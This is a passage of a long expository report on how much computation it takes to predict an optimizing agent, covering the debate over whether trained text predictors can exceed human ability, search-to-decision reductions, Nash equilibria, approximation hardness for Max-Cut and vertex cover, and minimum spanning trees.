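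Kosoy replied that this is possible "in special cases, not in the general case". Known theorems support that answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts, even though the answer is obvious for many programs. The time hierarchy theorem rules out a method that predicts the result of every program much faster than running it.

The Fibonacci program is also unusually wasteful, since even an ordinary loop that keeps the last two numbers would reach F(50) in 49 additions. So the example fits the limit from the last section, that an observer can save at most as much computation as the agent wastes. It refutes the claim that exact prediction always requires execution, but it is weak evidence about optimizers because a Fibonacci program doesn't choose between options. Neither side of the exchange gave evidence on how often an optimizer is one of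 the special cases.

### Three routes to a cheap prediction

The view that a goal often lets an observer predict an outcome with little computation combines three claims. The observer may need to predict less than the full output, the problem may have structure that makes the answer easy to find, or someone may have done most of the computation earlier. All three can be true of the same prediction. For example, a commentator who correctly says that a chess engine will win a simple endgame is predicting only the result, in a position with few pieces, after years of studying similar ones. We can't tell from the correct prediction alone which of these made it easy.

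Dennett predicts only part of the output in his examples of the trader and the politician. To test how much computation this saves, a researcher could choose a property in advance, such as who wins or how long a delivery route is, and compare the computation needed to predict it with that needed to find the whole answer. The prediction must also be more accurate than a simple guess from past frequencies. The prediction that Deep Blue will beat a beginner is accurate, but it requires no analysis of the position. It would be evidence against this approach if properties that people care about took as much computation to predict as the entire output.

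Evidence about problem structure includes proofs that a fast algorithm solves every instance of a certain kind, as with 2-SAT. Such a proof doesn't show how often those instances occur, so researchers also need to measure the difficulty of the problems agents face. A reduction from a hard problem would count against a general shortcut, as would experiments in which the best available predictors' running time grows as fast as the agent's when instances get larger.

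Earlier work can make a prediction seem to need less computation than it does. Cherniak reports that chess experts seem to recognise about 30,000 patterns of pieces, which take years of play to learn. These presumably help an expert to see quickly which half-dozen moves are plausible. Similarly, heavy computation during training lets a network make each later prediction with little computation, which is known as amortization. A fair test would count the training computation, divide it by the number of predictions, and check the network on instances unlike those it trained on. It would also limit the computation available for each prediction, since otherwise the network might be doing the search again. If accuracy fell to the level of guessing on new instances, the training would have produced only a store of old answers.

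## The dispute over what hard targets imply for trained predictors

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are trained predictors. During training, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued that, contrary to what people sometimes assume, such a model can become more able than the people whose writing it learned from, because predicting a text can take much more ability than writing it.

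Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, as in "8633, 89, 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A predictor that has read only "8633" must factor it to know that 89 comes next. Factoring 8633 is easy, because trying the primes in order succeeds at the 24th. If the primes have several hundred digits each, the writer's computer can multiply them almost instantly, but nobody is known to have a practical way to factor the product.

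Yudkowsky's second example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Cryptographers design these functions so that recovering the text from the string is infeasible. A writer can hash a text and print the hash before it, so the predictor has to recover the text from the hash. Yudkowsky does not expect GPTs to factor large numbers. The examples show only that a predictor may need more ability than the writer had.

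Ordinary text can have the same property. A scientist writing a results section reports what the experiment found, while a predictor must guess it in advance. A person can spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, but GPT-4 had to predict each token in one pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky put at roughly 200 sequential steps. A predictor must also predict which mistakes people will make. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who plays someone so well that she makes the errors they would have made, though she is less error-prone herself.

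### From a harder task to a different way of thinking

Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs' training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. The argument seems to run as follows:

1. Some text is too hard for any human to predict well.
2. A system with exactly human abilities would still make errors on that text, so training would keep rewarding improvements beyond human level.
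3. The task also differs from being a human. People who make up a nonsense word can say anything, but a predictor has to work out which word they will say.
4. How a system thinks depends on the task that shaped it.
5. A system that this task shaped will therefore probably not think like a human.

The first two steps are enough to show that human ability is not an upper limit. The conclusion about thinking also needs step 4, which Yudkowsky does not defend in detail. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that step 5 seems to depend on the task being different, not harder. The reviewer also objected that the title describes how GPTs work, whereas the post mostly supports a claim about what developers train them to do.

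Another commenter defended the comparison with humans by reading it as a claim that doing the task perfectly takes more than human ability, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. The commenter added that the same is true of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating digits of pi. That makes the claim easier to accept but less informative. If nearly every task is harder than being a human in this sense, we can't infer much about a particular system from how hard its training task is to do perfectly.

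### Christiano's replies

In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that GPT is best thought of as a predictor. He also expects it to think in ways very unlike humans and to become much smarter than them in the limit. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much one can infer from that limit about a system that is nowhere near it.

Christiano illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a trained policy that wins 33% of its games plays no better than someone choosing at random, so the difficulty of perfect play is not useful evidence of what the policy has learned.

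(The example needs an encryption method that mixes random data into each message. Otherwise a player could encrypt "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with the opponent's public key and see which result matches.)

Christiano applies the same reasoning to humans. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, and achieving nearly perfect fitness is probably harder than predicting text nearly perfectly. Yet people fall far short of perfect fitness, and the difficulty of reaching it doesn't make them more capable. A fairer comparison would use the performance each system reaches. Christiano thinks that matching GPT-4 at predicting text is probably much easier than matching humans at what they do.

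*Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* provides some evidence for this. It compared people and models in two experiments, one measuring how often their top guess was right and the other how much probability they gave the true next token. Humans did consistently worse than relatively small models. Those models were better than humans at the task they were trained on, but still below human level at most of the things people care about.

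Yudkowsky also says that GPTs have a harder task than a generative adversarial network (GAN), which only has to produce examples that a second network can't tell from real ones. A GAN can easily invent a realistic pair of a hash and its text by choosing the text first and then computing the hash. Christiano answers that if the GAN has to complete a given text convincingly, its task is even harder than prediction. Given a hash, for example, the GAN would have to produce a text that really has that hash, whereas a predictor can spread its probability over many texts.

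#### Ability learned by copying

Christiano's other reply distinguishes two possible sources of a model's ability. A model may need to understand the world to predict what a human would say. Or it may become able to solve problems *by* predicting what a human would say, because it learns the steps that people write down when they reason. Those steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead humans to them.

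A model given the first half of a news story can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict what a human would write while thinking through the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from following human reasoning. In 2023, Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. Direct prediction can use the model's large store of tacit knowledge about news stories, which people lack, but imitating human steps seemed to him the most useful approach for most economically important tasks.

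In this report's terms, copying human reasoning is close to replay, except that the model has learned the steps from examples and doesn't have the writer's program. Yudkowsky disputes the idea that prediction is mainly replay, arguing that you don't predict how a flint will break by becoming something that behaves like flint and then working out which flint to be. Christiano agrees that GPT probably doesn't choose a person to simulate and then simulate them. But a model can get much of its ability from human reasoning steps without containing a copy of any particular human.

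Christiano expected copying to matter very little for a nearly perfect predictor, because it would understand the problem well enough without copying. But he also expected AI to transform the world well before predictors became that good, so how much models rely on copying would remain an empirical question.

### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, accepts that predicting text doesn't limit a system to human intelligence, but rejects the comparison between that task and the one human brains face. Brains also learn partly by reducing the error in their predictions of sensory input. With no limit on resources, that task is about as hard as predicting the internet. Kulveit gives the example of a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper announcing the Higgs particle. To predict what would appear on the screen, the friend needed a model of enormous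 numbers of particle collisions and of the detectors and computers that processed them.

According to Kulveit, the two systems differ in the data they predict, how they are built and how much computation they can use. Both have limited resources, so a system may ignore a target that takes a lot of computation to predict, even if its training would reward success. Some people try to predict lottery numbers because the prize is large, but the prize doesn't make them able to do it.

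The difference matters most in Yudkowsky's example of a person who makes up random words. He imagines a mind that has read the person's whole social media history and can give a 20% probability to the next word being "mongo". Kulveit places such a mind among "weird and incomprehensible Gods". A bounded predictor, even a very smart one, would probably recognise that the words were random and spend its effort elsewhere.

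Kulveit treats human error similarly. Random errors are unpredictable, like lottery numbers. Systematic errors are predictable, but often the simplest way to predict them is to emulate the process that produced them. Suppose a pupil adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, and writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A model could work out the correct answer, 5/6, and then calculate how the pupil would go wrong, but it would take less computation to do the pupil's two additions. In this case limited resources make the predictor think more like the human. In other cases they could lead it to use very different methods, so Kulveit doesn't think a general comparison of difficulty can settle how a model thinks.

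Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, combine parts of both views. They argue that a capable language model can't simulate only a text's author, because what people write depends on the world around them. But they expect diminishing returns from simulating more of that world, so a model will probably represent an author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events.

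### How much a hard target changes the loss

The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. In base 2 the unit is bits, so a token assigned a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one assigned 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits.

Suppose the next token is A, B, C or D, chosen uniformly at random, and the preceding text contains the choice only in an encrypted form that the model can't break. If the model gives the options probabilities $q_A$, $q_B$, $q_C$ and $q_D$, its average loss is

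$L = -\tfrac{1}{4}(\log_2 q_A + \log_2 q_B + \log_2 q_C + \log_2 q_D)$

Unless the model breaks the encryption, its lowest possible average loss is 2 bits, which it gets by giving each option a probability of 1/4. Favouring one option, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, raises the average loss to about 2.07 bits. Once the model has learned that the four options are equally likely, learning more mathematics, or half of a codebreaking method, does not lower the loss further.

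Trying keys at random does slightly better if the model can recognise the right one. Suppose there are $2^{40}$ possible keys, with a new one chosen each time, and the model can try $2^{20}$ of them, about a million. It finds the key in about one case in a million, which reduces the average loss by 0.000002 bits. Doubling the number of guesses reduces the loss by another 0.000002 bits. To bring the loss down to 1 bit, the model must be able to try half of all the keys, which is about 550 billion guesses.

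Suppose that A, B, C and D are equally likely candidates for a chess engine's next move, and that a little search can show that some of them are bad. If the engine never plays a move that the search rules out, then eliminating one leaves three equally likely moves and a loss of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Eliminating a second reduces the loss to 1 bit, and eliminating a third reduces it to 0. A model that learns to look one move ahead therefore lowers its loss immediately, and can lower it again by looking further. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, so it can make use of these partial gains, which the cipher doesn't offer.

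How often a target appears also matters. If the encrypted choice occurs once in every million tokens, completely breaking the cipher lowers the average loss over all text by 0.000002 bits per token. A 0.001-bit improvement on a word that makes up one token in a hundred would lower the average loss by 0.00001 bits per token, five times as much. A network with limited capacity will tend to learn about the more common word first.

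This arithmetic supports Christiano and Kulveit on factoring and hashes. Both tasks lack a human ceiling, but training is unlikely to teach a model to do them. The arithmetic counts less against Yudkowsky's more ordinary cases. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss one in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A doctor writes that a patient developed confusion and tremors, and then reports the level of ammonia in the blood. The doctor has the test result, but the model has to predict it. In their example, the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word is "normal".

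If a model gives "normal" a probability of about 20% and that is the word in the report, its loss on the word is about 2.3 bits. If the model learned enough medicine to give "normal" 30% in cases like this, the loss would fall to 1.7 bits. Its loss can improve before it understands the whole disease. So on medical text, training can reward a long series of small improvements, and nothing in the loss makes them stop at the level of the doctor who wrote the report.

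### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Recent versions of Yudkowsky's argument mostly defend the claim that there is no human ceiling. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know whether language models will learn enough to automate scientific progress, but they say that training on human text is not a fundamental barrier. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), from the newsletter AGI Friday, adapts their medical argument to a new disease that no doctor understands. Doctors can still record that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. To keep getting better at predicting such records, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease. The newsletter also concludes that there is no clear ceiling, not that current models are smarter than humans.

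On the other side, Steven Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the competent behaviour of current language models comes largely from imitative learning, whereas in brains it comes from reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. This is close to Christiano's suggestion that models become capable by copying. It doesn't imply that they stop at human level, and Christiano didn't think it did.

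Scott Alexander takes a position closer to Kulveit's in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He argues that prediction shapes both brains and language models, but neither has to think about prediction while solving a problem. For example, someone doing arithmetic carries the one, even if they learned to do so partly by predicting what a teacher would say next.

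Alexander's main example is Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents the number of characters in the line as a position on a helix-like curve in six dimensions, and compares this with the line length by rotating the curves. People don't consciously count characters this way, although Alexander notes that neuroscientists have found similarly strange shapes in the brain cells that track location. Counting characters is easy for humans, so if Claude's method does count as unlike human thinking, the difference didn't arise because the target was too hard for them. This supports the LessWrong reviewer's objection to step 5.

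### Observations that could separate the two sides

Everyone in the exchange accepts that a perfect text predictor would be far more capable than any human, and that real models are far from perfect. They disagree about whether the hardest targets are a useful guide to what a real model learns, and about how much of its ability comes from copying human reasoning.

A participant in a later online discussion proposed an experiment that researchers could use to study the first question. They would train models on hashes followed by their original texts, starting with hash functions weak enough to reverse and gradually making them stronger. Both sides can accept that a model will learn to reverse a weak hash, even though no writer in the training data ever did so. The experiment would be informative where the network could carry out the full method but learning half of it wouldn't reduce the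 loss. If models often learned to reverse the hash anyway, the difficulty of a target would be a better guide to what they learn than Christiano and Kulveit suggest. If they learned only where partial progress reduced the loss, predicting what they learn would require knowing the shape of the loss as well as the task.

Christiano's news-story test addresses the second question, but it has become harder to interpret because developers now also train models on machine-written text and reward them for good answers. In 2024, a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of what a model learns from human text alone "academic". A model that answers better after reasoning in writing may have learned those steps from people or from being rewarded for correct answers. To tell which, researchers would need to test a model trained only to predict human text. They would also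 need to give it the same amount of computation with and without written reasoning, since reasoning in writing gives the model more steps.

Researchers could use the pupil's fractions to test how a model predicts mistakes. They could train a small network on this pupil's wrong answers and other pupils' correct ones. The network would output 2/5 for this pupil however it worked, so they would have to look inside it for the correct sum, 5/6. If 5/6 was present and changing it altered the prediction, the network would be working out the right answer and then the error, like Yudkowsky's actress. If the network only added the numerators and the denominators, it would be predicting the mistake by repeating the pupil's steps, as Kulveit expects.

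## Predicting whether a goal is reached, how well, and by which solution

Language models are trained to predict the exact next token, but people who forecast an agent often want to know much less. A customer waiting for a parcel may want to know whether the delivery planner will find a route that ends by six (success), how long the route will be (the score), or in what order the van will make its stops (the solution). For many hard problems, success is hardly easier to predict than the solution if the forecaster must also be right about altered versions of the problem. This is true even though a success forecast is a single bit, while naming one of the $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible routes through 20 stops takes about 56 bits.

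### From yes-or-no forecasts to a solution

Consider again the formula

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)

Suppose a solver finds a solution whenever one exists, and a predictor is always right about whether the solver will succeed. An observer who never sees the solver's output can still find a solution by asking the predictor about altered formulas:

1. Will the solver succeed if x has to be 0? Yes, so the observer keeps x=0.
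2. Will it succeed if x=0 and y has to be 0? No, because the first clause fails. So y=1.
3. Will it succeed if x=0, y=1 and z has to be 0? No, because the third clause fails. So z=1.

The three answers give the observer the solution x=0, y=1, z=1, without the reasons behind them. A formula with n variables takes n questions, plus one at the start if the observer doesn't know whether it has a solution. Theorists call this a search-to-decision reduction, because it turns a search problem into a series of decision problems. Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) point out in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* that such a reduction exists for every NP-complete problem.

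If each forecast takes time t, the observer has a solution within time nt, so a predictor of success can be at most about n times faster than the fastest solver. The gap is often much smaller, because each forecast leaves one fewer variable to set. If the predictor's running time grows as the golden ratio to the power n, like that of the Monien–Speckenmeyer algorithm, then all n forecasts together take about 1.6 times as long as one forecast for the whole formula. That is why the hundred forecasts in the earlier 100-variable example took 40,000 years rather than 2.5 million.

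This extends Kosoy's argument to predictions that can't replace the agent's answer. A single "yes" doesn't provide a solution, but a predictor that correctly answers yes or no for every altered formula is nearly as useful as a solver, so it must do nearly as much computation.

In chess, the value of a position is the result of perfect play by both sides: a win, a draw or a loss. A player with 36 legal moves who knows the exact value of the position each one leads to can pick a move that preserves the best achievable result, without looking further ahead. If the description of a position includes the counters for chess's draw rules, no game can go on forever, so a player who always moves to a won position eventually wins. Playing perfectly therefore takes at most a few dozen times as much computation per move as predicting the result of perfect play from any given position. Researchers have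 built a chess network that picks moves this way, using approximate predictions of the values.

### Why a win record is not enough

Suppose Deep Blue is playing a beginner, and an observer predicts, for each of its 36 legal moves, whether it would still win after making that move. The correct prediction is almost always yes, even for poor moves, so the predictions do little to distinguish good moves from bad ones. They would do so only if the opponent could punish the bad ones.

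A record of past games has a related weakness. It covers positions that players reach, while the reduction needs a prediction for the position after every legal move, including moves that give away the queen for nothing. Similarly, a company may know that its solver succeeds on 99% of the scheduling formulas that customers send. A predictor that always answers "yes" would be right on 99% of those formulas. But on the three-variable formula, it would answer "yes" to all three questions and lead the observer to x=0, y=0, z=0, which fails the first clause.

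Even a predictor that uses the formula has to be very reliable. If it is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, all 100 answers for a 100-variable formula will be right about 37% of the time. For 1,000 variables, that falls to about once in 23,000 attempts. The observer can check the finished assignment and, if it is wrong, try again with the variables in a different order. With 100 variables, they would probably succeed within a few attempts. Retrying fails if the predictor keeps making the same mistakes, as it might if formulas with many fixed variables are unlike anything in its training data.

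Real solvers also sometimes run out of time. A solver might succeed on the original formula but time out both when x is set to 0 and when x is set to 1, and the predictor would then correctly answer "no" in both cases. The reduction works for forecasts about a particular agent only if the agent still succeeds after the formula is altered.

Finally, the observer may find a different solution from the agent's. The three questions above led to x=0, but a solver that tries 1 first returns x=1.

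*On the Complexity of Computing Optimal Solutions*, by Chen and Toda, deals with the same ambiguity. It studies how hard it is to find a best solution when an algorithm must submit all its yes-or-no questions at once. For example, the formula (x or y) and (not x or not y) is true when exactly one variable is 1. The questions "Is there a solution with x=1?" and "Is there a solution with y=1?" both get the answer "yes", but x=1, y=1 is not a solution, because the two answers refer to different solutions.

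Chen and Toda's algorithm gets around this by adding random conditions, a technique from Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. Each condition covers a random set of variables and requires an even number of them to be 1. If it covers only x, then x must be 0, which leaves only the solution x=0, y=1. If it covers only y, the other solution is left. Once a single best solution remains, the simultaneous answers give the value of each of its variables. Each round isolates a best solution with a probability of at least 1/4, so with enough rounds the algorithm almost always finds one. Two runs can return different solutions because the conditions are random, and neither has to match the agent's.

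### When a solution certainly exists

For some problems, an observer knows in advance that a solution exists. Every composite number has a prime factor, so the observer can predict without any calculation that a perfect factoring program will succeed on 8633, or on a composite number with 600 digits. This prediction doesn't help anyone find the factors, and nobody is known to be able to factor products as large as those in Yudkowsky's example.

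Changing the goal makes the yes-or-no question informative again. The smaller factor of 8633 can't be more than 92, because 93² is greater than 8633. An observer could ask whether a program would succeed if it had to find a factor between 2 and 46, and then keep halving the range that remains. Seven correct answers are enough to find 89, and about a thousand would be enough for the 600-digit number. So a predictor that reliably answered such questions could be used to factor numbers.

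Bellare and Goldwasser showed that, if EE ≠ NEE, correct yes-or-no answers are not always enough to find a solution in polynomial time. The same question can have several kinds of proof, each with its own search problem. In their definition, search reduces to decision if a polynomial-time algorithm with access to correct yes-or-no answers can find at least one kind of proof. They constructed a problem in NP for which no such algorithm exists under this assumption. EE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time $2^{c2^n}$ for some constant c, and NEE is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in that time. The assumption that they differ is a version of P ≠ NP for much longer running times. Bellare and Goldwasser left open whether P ≠ NP itself would be enough.

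Earlier results, beginning with one by Valiant, concerned particular search problems, including some in which every instance has a solution, which makes the yes-or-no question trivial. Bellare and Goldwasser's result is stronger because it covers every kind of proof for the same question. But it is only evidence about specially constructed problems, none of which can be NP-complete.

Bellare and Goldwasser's candidate for a natural example comes from number theory. Dividing 10² by 77 leaves a remainder of 23, so 23 is a square modulo 77. One can prove this by giving either the number 10 or the factors of 77. For large numbers, they knew of no general way to find the factors from correct answers about which numbers are squares. If no such way exists, an observer with a perfectly reliable predictor of success could still be unable to find a solution.

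In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player, possibly a random one, such that no player would do better by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) gives the example of two hunters who can each go after a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, each gets 8. A hunter who chooses the hare always gets 1, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. This game has three equilibria: both hunt the stag, both hunt the hare, or each hunts the stag with probability 1/8. Knowing that the hunters will play an equilibrium is therefore not enough to predict which one.

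In larger games, finding any equilibrium seems to be hard. Goldberg explains why with a maze. A maze with one entrance must contain a dead end or a fork, since otherwise the path from the entrance would have nowhere to go. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist for a similar reason. A short program describes a network of one-way paths by giving the next and previous point for any point. The solver knows where one path starts and must find an end of some path. Such an end must exist, but a path can pass through up to $2^n$ points, so following it may take exponential time. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in this class.

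Finding an equilibrium of a game is very unlikely to be NP-complete, for a reason that Nimrod Megiddo found. A reduction from SAT to this problem would turn a formula with no solution into a game, and any equilibrium of that game would translate back into the answer "no solution". Since checking an equilibrium is quick, the equilibrium would be a short proof that the formula has no solution. Theorists doubt that all unsolvable formulas have short proofs almost as strongly as they doubt that P = NP.

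The evidence that equilibria are hard to find is therefore weaker than the evidence that SAT is hard. Goldberg acknowledges that every PPAD problem would be easy if P = NP, and that only a handful of problems were known to be PPAD-complete in 2011, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones. One reason to think PPAD-complete problems are hard is that any circuit can be used to describe the paths, and general circuits seem hard to analyse without running them.

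As with factoring, adding a requirement removes the guarantee that a solution exists. Goldberg notes that finding an equilibrium that gives a player at least a certain payoff is NP-complete. Finding the specific equilibrium that certain path-following algorithms reach is PSPACE-complete.

### Predicting the exact score

Christos Papadimitriou's textbook chapter *The Polynomial Hierarchy* compares four questions about a set of cities:

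- Is there a tour of at most B km?
- Is the shortest tour exactly B km?
- How long is the shortest tour?
- Which tour is the shortest?

A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these would give polynomial-time algorithms for the other three, so in this sense predicting the exact score is as hard as predicting the solution.

An observer who can reliably predict the length of the shortest tour can also find a shortest tour by altering the map. After predicting the length for the original map, they take each road in turn, make it extremely long, and predict again. If the predicted length hasn't changed, some shortest tour avoids that road, so they leave it long. If it has changed, they restore the road. Twenty cities have 190 roads between them, so after 191 predictions, including the first, the roads still at their original length form a shortest tour.

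This works only if the predictions are exact. If the best tour without a certain road is 1 km longer than the best tour with it, a predictor with an error of 5 km can't reliably show that the road matters.

Mark Krentel made a finer comparison in 1988 by counting how many yes-or-no questions about NP problems an algorithm needs answered. The largest group of mutual friends among 1,000 people has between 1 and 1,000 members, so ten questions are enough to find its size if each one halves the range. Finding the length of a shortest tour this way can take many more, because the distances may have many digits, and a 300-digit length takes about a thousand questions. Chen and Toda summarise Krentel's results as showing that, unless P = NP, computing the length of a shortest tour is strictly harder than computing the size of a largest group of friends, which implies that the difference is not just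 a weakness of the halving method.

The extra questions add precision. Halving the range settles the leading digits first, so an observer who wants only a rough length can stop early. But each question can still be NP-hard, so a rough estimate is easy to compute only if there is a way to get it without these questions.

### Predicting the score approximately

For some problems, we can bound the best score without finding the best solution. Max-Cut asks for a division of a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. Assigning each point by coin flip puts half the links between the groups on average, so the best score is between half the links and all of them.

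Michel Goemans and David Williamson narrowed this range in the 1990s with semidefinite programming, a type of optimization that algorithms can carry out to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Their method works as follows:

1. Give each point an arrow of length 1, which may point in any direction in a space with many dimensions.
2. Count a link as $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, where θ is the angle between the arrows at its two ends. A link between opposite arrows counts as 1, and a link between identical arrows counts as 0.
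3. Find the arrows that make the total, S, as large as possible. Any division into two groups corresponds to arrows in two opposite directions, so S is at least as large as the best cut.
4. Divide the space in half at random through the arrows' common starting point, and group the points by the side their arrows are on. This cuts a link with probability θ/180°, which is never less than about 0.878 times the amount the link contributed to S.

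The average cut found this way is at least 0.878S, and the best cut can't be smaller than the average, so

$0.878\,S \le \text{best cut} \le S$

For a triangle, the best arrows point 120° apart. Each of the three links counts as 0.75, which gives S = 2.25. The best score is a whole number between 1.98 and 2.25, so the observer can predict that it is 2 without comparing any divisions. In larger networks the range usually contains many whole numbers, but if an observer knows that an agent does at least as well as this method on average, they can put the agent's average score in the same range.

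Whether a fast method could give a better guarantee depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of either one leaves only one acceptable value for the other. An algorithm can quickly check whether some assignment satisfies every constraint by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences through the network. But Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the constraints from games in which every assignment fails nearly all of them.

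According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming. In 2014, Aaronson saw no firm consensus on whether the conjecture was true (*Subhash Khot’s prizewinning research*). OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, with a version in Lean. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Aaronson quotes, notes that OpenAI also proved the main applications directly, without going through unique games.

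Fortnow's list of the results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes the direct proof that approximating Max-Cut within any fixed factor above Goemans and Williamson's constant, about 0.878, is NP-hard, even if all links have equal weight. An observer can always estimate the best score to within a factor of 0.878 in polynomial time, but if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can always get within 0.88.

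The same list includes a similar threshold for vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few points as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. A simple method repeatedly takes a link with neither end chosen and chooses both. Any solution must include at least one of those two points, so this method never chooses more than twice the minimum. OpenAI proved that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

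These thresholds show that a rough forecast of the score can be easy to compute while a slightly better one is as hard as solving SAT. But they are worst-case results, and in many families of random instances the best score barely varies between instances, so an observer can often predict it much more accurately.

### Whether any agent could succeed

An observer who doesn't know which agent will face a task may want to know whether any agent could succeed at it. Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* classifies how hard this is to decide. In Stewart's model, an agent chooses actions and an environment responds by moving to a new state. A polynomial-time program lists the possible next states, given the history so far. The agent succeeds if it reaches a goal state within b actions, however the environment responds.

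The difficulty depends on how many states and actions there are:

| States | Actions | Up to b actions | Up to $2^b$ actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | P-complete | DEXPTIME-complete |
| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| 3 or more | 1 | co-NP-complete | co-NEXPTIME-complete |
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | NEXPSPACE-complete |

With two states, "goal" and "not yet", the environment can respond in only one way until the agent reaches the goal, so a plan is a list of actions. If only one action is available, there is only one plan, and checking it is in P. With two actions, the observer has to search for a list that works, which is NP-complete.

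A third state lets the environment respond in two ways before the agent reaches the goal. If the agent has only one action, the observer must check that every series of responses leads to the goal. This problem is co-NP-complete, so a "no" has a short proof (a series of responses that leads to failure), but a "yes" may not. If the agent has two actions, it needs a good reply to every response, as in a game, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

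A task with only three states and two actions can still be hard, because the environment's program can use the whole history. A series of left and right moves can encode a complicated game even though the current state contains little information. Most of the difficulty is in that program, so the number of states and actions is a poor measure of how hard a task is.

The right-hand column of the table allows exponentially longer runs, and its classes are the exponential counterparts of those beside it. Stewart gets the same classification for maintenance tasks, in which the agent must avoid bad states. If the agent must avoid them forever, no algorithm can always decide whether any agent could succeed. The environment could run an arbitrary computer program and enter a bad state if the program stops, so deciding this would require solving Turing's halting problem.

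With three or more states and two or more actions, the question is easier if the agent only needs to reach the goal for at least one series of responses from the environment. Deciding whether it can do so within b actions is P-complete in the first row of the table and NP-complete in all the others. The question is also easier if the observer knows the agent's program and the program runs in polynomial time. The observer can then treat the agent as part of the environment, which leaves only the environment's choices to check, as in the rows with one action. If the environment has no choices either, the observer can simulate the run to see whether it reaches the goal within b actions.

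## Problem structures in which the goal cheaply fixes the optimum

Some problems have enough structure that anyone can find the best answer with little computation. Kosoy exempts them from her argument, so its scope depends partly on how many such structures there are. To predict the agent's choice, an observer also needs to know whether the best answer is unique, since the agent could choose any of the equally good options.

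### Spanning trees

Suppose a council wants to connect four towns by road as cheaply as possible. The possible roads have these costs, in millions of euros:

| A–B | A–C | B–C | A–D | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The cheapest set of roads that connects every town is a minimum spanning tree. Here it has three roads, and there are 16 ways to connect the towns with three roads. Princeton's *Notes on Minimum Spanning Trees* (2009) give two rules that find the cheapest without comparing all 16:

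- Divide the towns into two groups that no accepted road joins yet, and accept the cheapest road between them.
- Find a loop that contains no rejected road, and reject the most expensive undecided road in it.

An agent that uses only the first rule might start by separating A from the other towns and accept A–B. It then separates A and B from C and D and accepts A–C. Finally, it separates D from the rest and accepts A–D, for a total of 7 million. An agent that uses only the second rule rejects B–C from the loop A–B–C, B–D from A–B–D, and C–D from A–C–D, which leaves the same three roads.

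The agents have to agree because all six costs are different. Suppose a network left out the cheapest road between two groups of towns. Adding that road would create a loop containing a more expensive road between the groups, and removing the expensive road would leave a connected network that costs less. So every cheapest network contains every road that the first rule accepts, which means there is only one cheapest network. An observer can predict it without knowing what algorithm the council's planner uses. If some roads cost the same, there may be several cheapest networks, and the choice depends on how the planner breaks ties.

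Twenty towns have 190 possible roads between them and about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ spanning trees. An observer can find the cheapest tree in a few thousand steps by sorting the roads from cheapest to most expensive and accepting each one that doesn't complete a loop with those already accepted. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe a method that confirms a tree is the cheapest in time proportional to the number of roads. Nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a tour of the towns is the shortest.

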